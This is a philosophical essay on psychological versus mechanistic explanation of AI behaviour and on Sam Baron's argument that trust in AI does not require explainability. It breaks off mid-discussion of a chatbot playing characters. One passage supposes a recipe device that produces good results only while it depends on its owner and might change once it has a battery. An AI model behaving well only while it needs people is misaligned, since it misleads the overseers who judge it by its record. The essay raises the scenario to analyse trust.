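# Psychological and Neuroscientific Explanation, and What Each Contributes to Understanding AI Systems

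## Two ways to explain behaviour, and what a neural network is

A person's behaviour can be explained psychologically, by her beliefs, desires and intentions, or neuroscientifically, by biological or physical processes in her brain. Now that AI systems hold conversations, write software and refuse requests, researchers ask whether either kind of explanation, or some counterpart of it, can account for what these systems do.

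A woman takes an umbrella on her way out. We can explain this by saying that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. We can also explain it by saying that motor neurons in her spinal cord fired, her arm muscles contracted and her hand closed round the handle. Both explanations can be true of the same movement. Philosophers call states such as her belief and her desire propositional attitudes, because each is directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false. Here the propositions are that it will rain and that she stays dry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* includes almost the same pair among its examples.

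### Different questions, different predictions

Every explanation has two parts, the thing to explain (the explanandum) and whatever explains it (the explanans). In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2018) drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to show AI researchers how people handle explanations. He treats an explanation as the answer to a why-question, and he reports wide agreement that people who ask why something happened are implicitly asking why it happened *rather than something else*. The event that happened is the fact, and the event that might have happened instead is the foil.

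The right explanation of why she took the umbrella depends on the foil. If the question is why she took it rather than leaving it in the stand, her belief about the rain is a good answer. If the question is why she took an umbrella rather than a raincoat, that belief doesn't answer it, because it is an equally good reason to take the raincoat. If the question is why her hand closed on the handle rather than hanging limp, as it did in the week after her operation, the answer has to mention nerves. Miller cites two philosophers who deny that every why-question has a foil, because they think a person asking out of curiosity may simply want the unbroken chain of causes. Still, stating the foil removes much of the apparent rivalry between the two answers.

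The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller also cites, divides "why" differently, into "how come?" and "what for?" Planets are round because of physics, but their roundness has no purpose. Ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. The woman moved her arm for a purpose, so both questions apply to the movement. If her arm had jerked in a spasm, only "how come?" would have an answer.

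The two answers also lead to different predictions. Suppose someone has already taken the umbrella. Anyone who knows that the woman expects rain and wants to stay dry can guess that she will look for a raincoat or borrow from a neighbour. Fritz Heider, a founder of the psychology of how people explain one another's conduct, thought this flexibility of means was the mark of intentional action. Miller repeats an illustration in which Romeo climbs or knocks down a wall that separates him from Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn towards a magnet stop at the wall. A list of the neurons that fired this morning would not help anyone predict that the woman will look for a raincoat. It would help them predict, as her beliefs would not, that an anaesthetic near the right nerve will leave her arm hanging, however sure she is that it will rain.

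In *Forms of explanation and why they may matter*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (2018) says each field has its own templates, which are standard forms with slots to fill. In the belief-desire template, a person chooses an option because she believes it is more likely than the others to bring about an outcome she prefers. In the neuroscientific template, the slots hold groups of nerve cells that excite or inhibit one another or change the strength of one another's connections. He sees no straightforward translation between the two. Although he was defending psychology against a takeover by neuroscience, he concedes that psychology cannot explain everything. For example, human colour vision has three dimensions because the retina has three types of colour receptor, an explanation that no account of people's beliefs or desires could have provided.

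A belief can explain an action without justifying it or being true. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so nothing justifies the murder, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* points out that his belief still explains it. Similarly, the woman's belief explains why she has an umbrella even if the day stays dry.

Most philosophers hold that beliefs and desires explain what we do only if they help to cause it. Many also accept that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) calls the completeness of the physical. But if neurons and muscles are sufficient to cause an arm to move, it is unclear what a belief could contribute. Some philosophers, such as Lynne Rudder Baker, would rather give up the principle than the everyday practice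 of explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs. The puzzle is how psychological and neuroscientific explanations can both cite causes of the same movement, and it does not make either less useful for its own question.

### A chatbot that refuses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for step-by-step instructions for making a poison gas, and the chatbot declines. A psychological explanation is that the chatbot recognised that the instructions could help someone to kill, and wanted to avoid that. Another explanation describes what happened inside the chatbot. A program turned the request into numbers, and a long calculation on those numbers gave high probabilities to the words of a refusal.

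A chatbot has no brain, so the wider term "mechanistic" is more accurate than "neuroscientific" for an explanation of its inner workings. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies a system's parts, how they act on one another, and how they are organised to produce the behaviour. This kind of explanation works for clocks and brains, and perhaps for chatbots.

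Here too the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the chatbot refuses because it recognises a danger and wants to avoid it, then it should also refuse when the same request comes in Portuguese or inside a short story, and it should readily explain which household cleaners nobody should mix. If it merely reacts to the word "gas", it may comply with the request inside the story but refuse to answer a question about a gas bill. Researchers can therefore test the psychological explanation, at least as a claim about the pattern of the chatbot's behaviour. The mechanistic explanation predicts that an engineer could turn the refusal into compliance by altering some part of the calculation, without changing the request.

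A psychological explanation may sound natural, but that is poor evidence that it is right. In 1944 Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. If people describe simple shapes this way, they will also describe an AI system that answers in full sentences this way.

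### Units, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers. Each layer consists of many small steps called units, or artificial neurons. A unit takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a separate number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule is to keep the sum if it is positive and otherwise output zero. The result is the unit's activation, which goes on to the next layer.

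Take a unit with three inputs, weights of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.5. If the inputs are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, the sum is

0.8 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 0.7

and the activation is 0.7. If the inputs are 0.2, 1.5 and 0.5, the sum is

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.79

and the activation is 0. The weights were the same both times. Weights belong to the network and stay fixed while people use it; activations change with every input.

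Training sets the weights, usually starting from random values. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would reduce or increase the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next example. Suppose that, for the inputs 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, a higher activation would have reduced the error. Raising a weight has more effect where the input is larger, so the program moves each weight in proportion to its input. With a step of 0.1, the weights become 0.9, −0.35 and 0.5. With the bias unchanged, the same inputs now give an activation of 1.225. Nobody chose these new weights, and the procedure adds no label explaining what the unit is for.

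A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The last layer produces a score for each token. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. If only three tokens were possible after the request about the gas, "Sorry" with a score of 2, "Sure" with 1 and "Here" with 0, the formula would give them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program picks a token, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the whole network again for the next one, so a refusal of forty tokens takes forty runs.

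Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, where the target is always the token that comes next. The resulting model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, as a page of exam problems would. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. They use sample conversations and also adjust the weights to make answers more probable when human raters or automatic graders score them highly. Much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse comes from this further training, which in the toy example would raise the score of "Sorry" and lower the score of "Sure".

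### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

A company that has trained a model can print out every weight in it. In the radio interview *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), on the Philosopher's Zone, the philosopher Sam Baron said that opening up ChatGPT and looking at 175 billion connections would give us no insight, mainly because the system is so complex. Size is certainly part of the problem, but the same problem arises in networks with only a few weights.

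Consider a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1. Unit A computes *x* + *y*, and unit B computes *x* + *y* − 1. Each unit outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network outputs A − 2B.

| *x* | *y* | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Most people would want that sentence as an account of what the network does, but it isn't in the list of weights. One gets it by working through the cases and noticing a pattern.

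Another network can give the same four outputs with different weights. Its unit C computes *x* − *y* and its unit D computes *y* − *x*, each again giving zero instead of a negative number, and the output is C + D. But if both inputs are 0.5, the network with A and B gives 1 and the network with C and D gives 0. Someone who had seen only the four cases would have no reason to expect this difference. It can be calculated from the weights, but only if someone thinks to try that case.

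There are four cases to try here. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, and real requests are longer, so nobody will find the pattern in a chatbot's refusals by trying every possible request.

Millière and Buckner argue that one could in principle write down an entire language model as a single giant mathematical function, but that this alone would be useless for explaining how the model behaves in a specific context. Someone with the function could predict the model's response to any request, or at least its exact probabilities, but only by running the calculation, which means letting the model respond. They would learn that the model refuses a request, but not what about the request made the difference or which rewording would have changed the outcome.

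The same goes for the popular remark that a chatbot only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for treating such remarks as settling what a model can or cannot do. A model predicts tokens whether it refuses or complies. In Miller's terms, token prediction is true of both the fact and the foil, so it cannot explain why one happened rather than the other, just as the rain could not explain the choice of the umbrella over the raincoat.

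Although people often call neural networks black boxes, their developers can record every activation, change one of them and run the same request again, which no neuroscientist can do with a living person. A field of research uses this access to look for mechanisms. But developers start without a description, less detailed than the weights, that picks out the parts and differences that matter.

It is unclear whether that description would be psychological. Jonathan Baron imagines a computer model of a brain that behaves just as real brains do. To understand why it does what it does, he writes, "we would need a psychology of our computer program." A language model is not a copy of a brain, so his conclusion does not automatically apply to one. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that causal explanations suit black-box models better, because explaining a decision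 by reasons presupposes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and these models do not meet that condition. The disagreement also bears on trust, since Sam Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, finds it plausible that some kinds of trust, though not the kinds appropriate to AI, require explainability. Mechanistic explanation is difficult too, because it needs parts with jobs that a person can understand, and training may not produce any. So it is an open question whether either kind of explanation carries over from the woman with the umbrella to the chatbot, and what would count as evidence that it does.

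## Baron's distinction and his argument about trust in AI

Sam Baron thinks that any trust that requires an explanation is the wrong kind to place in an AI system. He therefore disagrees with the common view that nobody should trust an AI system until somebody can explain it. Shen (2022) notes that many people tout interpretability, the ability to understand a model's inner workings, as necessary for trust. In September 2024, the Australian government's policy on its own use of AI recommended explainable AI as a way to raise public trust, which was low.

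In the Philosopher's Zone interview, Baron talks about understanding how a system processes information and about understanding why a person acts as she does. Understanding the processing requires a neuroscientific or mechanistic explanation, and Baron compares our ignorance of how information moves through a trained network to our ignorance of how it moves through the brain. Understanding why a person acts requires a psychological explanation, which refers to her mental states, such as a feeling of moral obligation. Baron uses the word "explainability" for both, so it helps to ask which he means at each step of his argument.

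### The argument in five steps

Baron's paper discusses seven notions of trust, which he sorts into moderate and strong. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Someone can reasonably rely on a system because it has a good record, even if nobody can explain it.
2. Moderate trust is reliance plus something else, such as an unquestioning attitude or a grant of discretionary authority. The extra part doesn't require an explanation either.
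3. Strong trust expects the trusted party to act out of goodwill or moral commitment, so it is reasonable only if one understands why that party acts.
4. Present AI systems lack the mental states that strong trust looks for, so it is a mistake to trust them in this way.
5. Explainability is therefore not necessary for the kinds of trust that are appropriate for AI.

Baron denies a strict requirement. He agrees that people rely on a system more easily when they can explain it or know that someone else can. He also says a society that insisted on understanding its complex systems might be morally healthier, even if it lost some efficiency.

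### How far a good record goes

In Baron's example of reliance without explanation, someone finds an alien device in a field. The device recommends recipes, and over time she discovers that it is extremely good at matching her tastes. Nobody can explain it, even in principle, but Baron thinks it is perfectly fine for her to rely on it. This goes further than the familiar point that most of us drive cars we don't understand, because a mechanic does understand the car.

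Suppose she has tried 300 of the recipes and liked them all. If one recipe in a hundred were bad, at random, the chance of 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So she has decent evidence that the device fails less than once in a hundred times. For equally good evidence that it fails less than once in a million times, she would need to try about three million recipes. A record must be much longer to provide evidence against rare failures than against common ones, and a rare failure can kill somebody.

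Now suppose she invites a friend who is allergic to nuts. She has never asked the device for a recipe without nuts, so she can learn very little from the 300 dinners. She might learn a lot from an explanation of how the device chooses ingredients. Baron's answer is to test more widely. He says we can measure a diagnostic system's accuracy in America, Australia and Europe without looking inside it. Wider testing works when people can guess which differences matter. But nobody at Tesla seems to have guessed that its self-driving software would mistake a full moon for an orange traffic light and slow the car down on the highway.

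Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025), claiming that the opacity of these systems makes them inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson defended Baron in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025). He describes Baron's view as allowing us to trust unexplainable AI "given a sound inductive basis", and argues that the case for that view is stronger than Fan thinks.

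The objection from opacity could mean two things. If it means that we shouldn't trust an opaque thing however good the evidence, it seems to rule out trusting our friends, whose brains we understand no better than we understand a chatbot. A defender could answer that we understand our friends through their reasons, but that point is about strong trust, and Baron already accepts it there. If the objection means that opacity undermines the evidence, it is more serious, because someone who doesn't know why a system has done well can't easily tell when it will stop doing well.

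Duede (2022) argues for something close to this. He denies that "brute inductive considerations", such as the past performance of a particular model or of deep learning in general, can justify scientists in relying on deep learning. Peters (2024), by contrast, argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that every induction can go wrong, including those that scientists make without AI. Peters is right that a risk of error can't by itself disqualify a method. Medicine has many examples, such as paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026, *Justifiability and AI*).

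But our trust in paracetamol rests on more than a long run of relieved headaches. Babic and colleagues say that we trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the institutions that run and check them. Those institutions decide which patients to include, and they keep looking for harm after the drug is on sale. The recipe device has no such backing. It therefore matters a great deal whether a system's inductive basis is "sound". It seems fair to grant Baron that an opaque system can have a sound basis, and to grant Fan that many do not.

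A record also needs outputs that someone can check. Robbins (2025), in *When Is Explainable AI Useful?*, separates outputs that people can verify from outputs that they can't. People can test a recipe by cooking it, and a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. But if a system rates a prisoner as dangerous and the board refuses him parole, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended. For systems like this, the first premise may be true but of little use, because the record it requires doesn't exist.

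### Trust that stops asking questions

In one form of moderate trust, a person relies on something and stops asking whether she should. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, similarly describe trusting an AI system as relying on it without monitoring it. Baron says this unquestioning attitude is partly a decision. We sometimes adopt it because constant questioning would stop us from using the thing at all.

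That shows that people can stop asking questions without being given an explanation, though they can also do so foolishly. On Baron's account, the attitude is reasonable only to the extent that evidence shows the system has worked well over time. But someone who has stopped checking won't notice if the system starts to perform badly.

The other moderate form is discretionary authority, which Baron compares to giving a lawyer power of attorney. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, applies the idea to hospitals. A doctor used to decide from her own observations whether a frail patient should have a certain treatment. Now she decides largely by a colour-coded risk score that an AI system calculates from the patient's records. She has handed over some of her discretion, and Nickel counts this as trust if the doctor both predicts that the system will do the job well and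 holds that it ought to, because that is what it is for. If she uses the score only because she has no other option, she doesn't trust it.

Nickel says any duties suggested by the word "ought" belong to the people who build and deploy the AI application, who owe the doctor a system that works. He calls the application itself "the object, but not the bearer, of a moral obligation". Baron agrees that when a car breaks down, the manufacturer may have let the driver down but the car hasn't. By contrast, Kelp and Simion (2024) hold in *Trustworthy AI* that an AI system can have obligations of its own, which come from its functions.

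Other philosophers deny that any of this is trust. Nickel reports the view of Mark Ryan, who thinks that trust involves ascribing goodwill or responsibility to whatever one trusts. Ryan notes that we would hesitate to say an AI system had betrayed us. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, reports a widely held view that scientists can have relationships of trust only with agents whom others can hold to account. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, treat trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", and the disagreement is largely about what that factor has to be. If Ryan is right, Baron's second premise describes reliance rather than trust. Baron would then have to say that no kind of trust suits AI, but he could still say that the doctor may use the risk score without an explanation of how it works.

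For that, she does need to know what the score is for, how well it has performed and who is responsible for it. None of this is a mechanistic or psychological explanation of the system.

### Accurate systems in human hands

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) raises a more practical difficulty. When AI systems are used for high-stakes decisions, a person usually makes the final decision. Her decisions will be as good as the system's only if she follows it when it is right, and better only if she also overrules it when it is wrong.

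In a hypothetical example, a doctor and an AI system each judge whether 100 scans show a tumour. The doctor judges 80 correctly and the system 90. They disagree on 22, of which the system gets 16 right and the doctor 6. If the doctor always follows the system, she will be right 90 times. If she could tell who was right in each disagreement, she would be right 96 times. If she sticks to her own view in 72 per cent of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, she will be right only about 83 times. The system's record is a reason for her to follow it in general, but she can't use that record to identify the 6 cases where she is right and the system is wrong.

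The figure of 72 per cent comes from an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), which Buijsman describes. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and could change their answers after seeing those of a system that was 86 per cent accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. Buijsman gives their accuracy as 55.5 per cent without the system and 53.9 per cent with it. The participants clearly gained nothing from the system, though the drop is a little puzzling, because even occasionally switching to its much more accurate answers should normally help.

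People don't adjust well to a model's stated accuracy either. In a study by Yin and colleagues (2019), participants agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and still agreed 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate.

People can also rely on AI too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Those with a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those with one that was 75 per cent accurate, and spent less time and clicked less. Something very like Baron's unquestioning attitude made their work worse. In a study by Nicolas Spatola (2024), people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and others answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more and kept relying on it after its answers got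 worse.

Baron could reply, with some justification, that these people relied badly, and that this doesn't make explanation a condition of relying well. Besides, the usual kinds of explanation don't seem to help much. Buijsman cites several studies in which showing people which inputs had mattered most to a system's output improved their decisions little or not at all. He points out that the explanations didn't help people predict the system's outputs either, so they probably hadn't given anyone much understanding. In a few other studies, explanations designed for the particular task did reduce over-reliance, so the evidence that better explanations would lead to better decisions is promising but limited.

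Buijsman's second argument concerns the people affected by AI decisions. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know the reasoning behind it, or she can't say where it went wrong. Baron himself gives the example of someone who receives a large debt notice from Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, and learns only that an AI system calculated the debt. He says she needs an explanation that lets her challenge it. So fairness may require an explanation even if trust doesn't. The Australian policy could therefore be right to call for explainable AI but mistaken in giving trust as the reason.

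Buijsman accepts that his argument from outcomes gives hospitals and agencies no reason to reject an opaque system that produces better results in use. He recommends using such systems where a person can still explain the final decision. In one design for diagnosing sepsis, the system suggests hypotheses and further tests, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from the results. If the patient asks why, the doctor can give her own reasons by pointing to the tests and saying what she concluded from them, without anyone having to examine the network's inner workings.

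### Why a brain scan would not be enough

In strong trust, the motive matters as well as the result. Baron gives the example of asking someone to look after a cat. If you expect her to feel morally obliged to do it, or to do it out of goodwill towards you, he says your trust is reasonable only when you understand why she acts.

Suppose Ana feeds your cat because she promised to, and Ben feeds it because he wants to read the letters on your kitchen table. You can rely on either of them to feed the cat, at least while there are letters to read. But if you want someone who cares about your interests, you need to know what each of them believes and wants, which takes a psychological explanation.

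A good justification for an act, such as feeding the cat, is not enough for strong trust, which depends on the person's goodwill. Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move a person to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he thinks he may have a contagious disease and can't be bothered to ask his doctor for a test. There are excellent reasons to give blood, but we can't infer John's goodwill from them. So when Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a justifiable AI model without an explanation, they must mean something weaker than strong trust.

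A complete scan of Ben's brain while he opens the tin might predict every movement of his hand. But it wouldn't reveal that he was after the letters unless someone already knew which patterns of brain activity go with which motives. Researchers could learn that only by comparing scans with what people want, as shown by their words and actions. With that knowledge, the scan could be good evidence for a psychological explanation, perhaps better than Ben's own word. A neuroscientific explanation also isn't necessary for strong trust, since people trusted their friends long before anyone could scan a brain.

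This makes it misleading for Baron to say in the interview that we need to understand how AI makes its decisions if we are to trust it to act out of goodwill. With a friend, we need to know why she decides as she does, and we can know that without knowing anything about how her brain does it. A full mechanistic explanation of a chatbot might still leave out what strong trust requires. One reason to care more about mechanism in a chatbot than in a friend is that a chatbot's kind words are weaker evidence of kindness, because developers train chatbots to produce text that people rate highly. Researchers may have to look inside the chatbot for better evidence.

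Baron's third premise requires some good reason to think that the trusted party means well, but not a full account of its motives. Someone might object that even this asks too much, since trust seems to begin where understanding ends. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) treats trust as an inferior substitute for explanation, because people who merely trust can't fully connect new knowledge with what they already understand. But parents who leave a child with a new babysitter after a short conversation could hardly give a full account of her motives, and that conversation and a friend's recommendation can still give them good reason to think that she means well.

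### If an AI system has beliefs and goals

Baron's fourth premise is about the AI systems in general use in March 2025. He said then that they don't have minds, and that he found it quite implausible that they could form moral beliefs or have anything like goodwill, which even many animals may lack. He allowed that later systems might differ. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, but the premise could hold even if they do, because it requires only that AI systems lack goodwill and moral commitment. Like a competent swindler, a system could have beliefs and goals but no goodwill or moral commitment.

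Even so, beliefs and goals would raise a problem for the first premise. Suppose the recipe device wants its owner to keep it plugged in and believes that good recipes will achieve this. Her 300 good dinners are then evidence of how it behaves while it needs her, but they may be poor evidence of how it will behave once it has a battery. Wider testing might still reveal a change in its behavior, so an explanation wouldn't be strictly necessary. But if she knew what the device wanted, she could predict when the recipes would stop being good, which she couldn't do from the record alone.

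If an AI system did have goodwill, strong trust in it might be appropriate. By Baron's third premise, that trust would require understanding why the system acts, so his conclusion would no longer hold for that system. People would also have to find out which systems had goodwill, and behavior alone might not reveal this. A device that cared about its owner could offer her the same recipes as one that only wanted to stay plugged in.

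Meanwhile, Baron suggests that we can place strong trust in the people who design, sell and use AI. A hospital may trust a company to act in good faith and not to release a system before it is safe. By the third premise, the hospital then needs to understand why the company's managers act as they do, which it can't learn from research on the network.

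## Psychological explanation and whether it can be true of a machine

An AI system without goodwill might still have beliefs and goals. Whether any machine has them depends on what it takes to believe or want something, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

### Reasons that are also causes

The usual definition of a psychological explanation goes back to "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. On his view, a desire and a belief together explain what someone does. She wants, or otherwise favours, actions of a certain kind, such as those that would keep her dry, and she believes that this particular action is of that kind. The desire and belief must cause the action and make it reasonable from her point of view, even if they don't justify it, as Othello's didn't justify killing Desdemona.

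Davidson added the second condition because people often have reasons that they don't act on. Suppose that Ben, who feeds your cat so that he can read your letters, also promised to feed it and would like to keep his word. Either desire would make it reasonable for him to feed the cat. If he acted only on the first, he fed the cat because he wanted to read your letters, and his promise doesn't explain what he did. Davidson thought this "because" had to be causal, since nobody had given another good account of the difference between having a reason and acting on it.

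Even the two conditions together are not quite enough. Davidson later imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and believes that letting go would do it, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused his hand to open, and opening it served his desire, but his hand slipped, so he didn't let go for that reason or perform any action at all. Davidson never managed to say exactly how a belief and desire must cause an action for someone to be acting on them. So nobody has fully stated, even for people, the standard we use when we ask whether a machine acts for reasons.

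People usually explain an action without mentioning the belief behind it, as in "I took the umbrella because it was raining". Some philosophers conclude that the rain itself, not a mental state, is the reason. Freitag, in *Reasons and 'because'*, replies that such sentences have two uses. A speaker may be citing an alleged fact as an explanation, or she may be expressing the belief that was her reason. This distinction is useful with machines, since "The heating came on because it was cold" can be a good explanation even if the thermostat had no reason for anything.

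Character traits explain actions differently, by fitting them into a pattern in a person's life. We might say that the woman took her umbrella because she is cautious, but a cautious person might equally have stayed at home. To explain why she took it, we still need her belief about the rain and her wish to stay dry. Similarly, saying that a chatbot refused a request because it is a cautious model fits the refusal into a pattern but doesn't fully explain it.

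Psychologists also explain behaviour with models of memory and attention. Perhaps the woman later leaves her umbrella on the train because a phone call took up the attention she needed to remember it. This explanation may be correct, but it doesn't make leaving the umbrella reasonable, since she wanted to keep it. An explanation like this can be excellent science without being a psychological explanation in Davidson's sense.

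### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Davidson's definition doesn't settle which facts about a brain or a machine make it true that the thing has a belief. Philosophers have given very different answers, and it helps to apply them to some machines. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is below 22 degrees and off when it is above. A chess program chooses moves. A chatbot plays characters. One user asks it to be a Victorian landlady who thinks railways are a menace, another asks it to be a railway engineer who thinks they are the safest way to travel, and it argues each side fluently.

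Dennett had the most generous answer. He held that if we can predict a system's behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He called this method of prediction the intentional stance. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, describes it alongside Dennett's two other stances. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do using its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore most of the physics and use what we know about how the thing is meant to work, as we might use a diagram of a chainsaw.

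The intentional stance is useful because it helps us predict what the chess program will do without reading its code. Suppose the program has 30 legal moves. If we assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, we can rank the moves from best to worst and expect it to play one of the top four.

Describing a thermostat in psychological terms gains us much less. We could say that it wants the room to be at 22 degrees and believes that the room is colder, but the rule its makers built into it is just as short and lets us predict just as much. Dennett sometimes applied the intentional stance to thermostats. But *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes his position as being that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. It is hard to see how a thermostat could meet that condition.

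A common complaint is that this turns beliefs into convenient fictions. Dennett answered it in "Real Patterns" (1991) by comparing beliefs to a pattern in a noisy picture. Suppose a grid of 10,000 squares shows ten black and white stripes, except that 100 of the squares are the wrong colour. Listing the colour of every square takes 10,000 bits, one for each. We could instead say "ten stripes" and list the exceptions. Fourteen bits are enough to identify any square, so the exceptions take 1,400 bits, and the whole description is far shorter. Dennett counted a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list. Without the exceptions, the description is even shorter and still right about 99 per cent of the squares.

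He thought beliefs and desires were like the stripes. They leave out nearly everything about the brain and sometimes lead to wrong predictions, but someone who refused to use them would miss something real. So on his account, a language model has beliefs only if attributing them to it makes much of its behaviour easier to predict.

### Dispositions

Dispositionalists say that to have a belief is to be disposed to behave in certain ways, including in situations that never arise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version of this view. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Each definition depends on the other, so nobody can check for a single belief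 on its own. We have to ask whether the whole set of dispositions fits something that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants.

If someone holds a match under a thermostat in a freezing room, it turns the heating off. That would be a sensible way to keep the room at 22 degrees if the room were hot, so the thermostat seems to meet Stalnaker's definition of believing, falsely, that the room is hot. A dispositionalist can accept this or require a richer set of dispositions than one switch can supply. The chess program comes closer to meeting that requirement because it has many dispositions that fit together, but they all concern the board. It won't offer its opponent a bribe or suggest a draw because it is late, and this limits what we can mean when we say that it wants to win.

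Some dispositionalists think belief also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences. On Eric Schwitzgebel's version of this view, a machine without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires consciousness. They argue that if aliens arrived on Earth, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious.

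### Sentences in the head

Jerry Fodor thought that what is inside the system matters. In 1987 he proposed that a theory is really about beliefs and desires only if the states it describes can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied, they cause things, and the generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. One such generalisation is that someone who wants an outcome, and believes that an action will produce it, will usually take that action unless something else matters more to her.

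The chess program has some promising candidates for psychological states. Its record of where the pieces are can be right or wrong. If an engineer changed the record to show a bishop one square to the left, the program would choose moves for that position instead of the one on the board. The record therefore causes the moves, and it combines with the program's scoring of positions in roughly the way beliefs combine with desires.

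Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This description helped predict the program's moves, but nothing in its code represented the idea, and the early queen moves were a by-product of other rules. Dennett called this a belief. Fodor did not think it was a clear case of one, because no single state both represented the idea and caused the moves. On Fodor's account, we can predict everything a system does and still be wrong about what it believes.

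The thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room warms. The bend causes the switching, and we could perhaps say it misrepresents the room's temperature when someone holds a match to the strip. But the bend doesn't combine with anything else to produce a new conclusion, so the thermostat doesn't meet the third condition.

For a psychological explanation to be true of a language model, the model would have to contain states that stand for such things as Paris being in France, and these states would have to cause its answers and combine with one another as beliefs do. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein examine a longer list of conditions: the states should carry information about the world, produce behaviour, follow everyday patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and have acquired their function through selection. They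 say the model would also need dispositions to act. We can find out whether the representations exist only through experiments inside networks.

### If nobody has beliefs

In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), Paul Churchland argued that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory of how people work, and a bad one. He said it can't explain why we sleep, how we learn to catch a ball or what goes wrong in mental illness, and that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. He expected neuroscience to replace it, as modern chemistry replaced the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. If he is right, it is false that the woman took her umbrella because she believed it would rain. Few philosophers have accepted his conclusion.

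If Churchland is right, the thermostat, the chess program and the chatbot have no beliefs, but neither do the people who made them, so lacking beliefs would not distinguish a chatbot from a person. But Churchland's argument is about how brains work, so it doesn't rule out a machine that has beliefs. An engineer who accepted the argument could still build a machine out of stored sentences and rules for acting on them. The theory that explains behavior by beliefs might be true of that machine, even though it was false of the engineer.

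The best reply to Churchland is that the everyday theory so often predicts what people do. Two people agree on the phone to meet at a café at noon on a Tuesday next month, and both turn up. No neuroscientist could have predicted that from their brains. Churchland could answer that false theories also make good predictions, as Ptolemy's astronomy did for the planets. But astronomers gave up Ptolemy's theory for a better one, and nobody has a better way to predict who will come to the café. Until somebody does, it seems reasonable to keep thinking that people have beliefs.

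### A chatbot in character

The chatbot is a harder case than the other two machines. While it plays the landlady, her beliefs predict what it will say, so anybody can guess its answer if a user asks whether she would send her children to Brighton by rail. In the next conversation it plays an engineer, and the same guess would be wrong.

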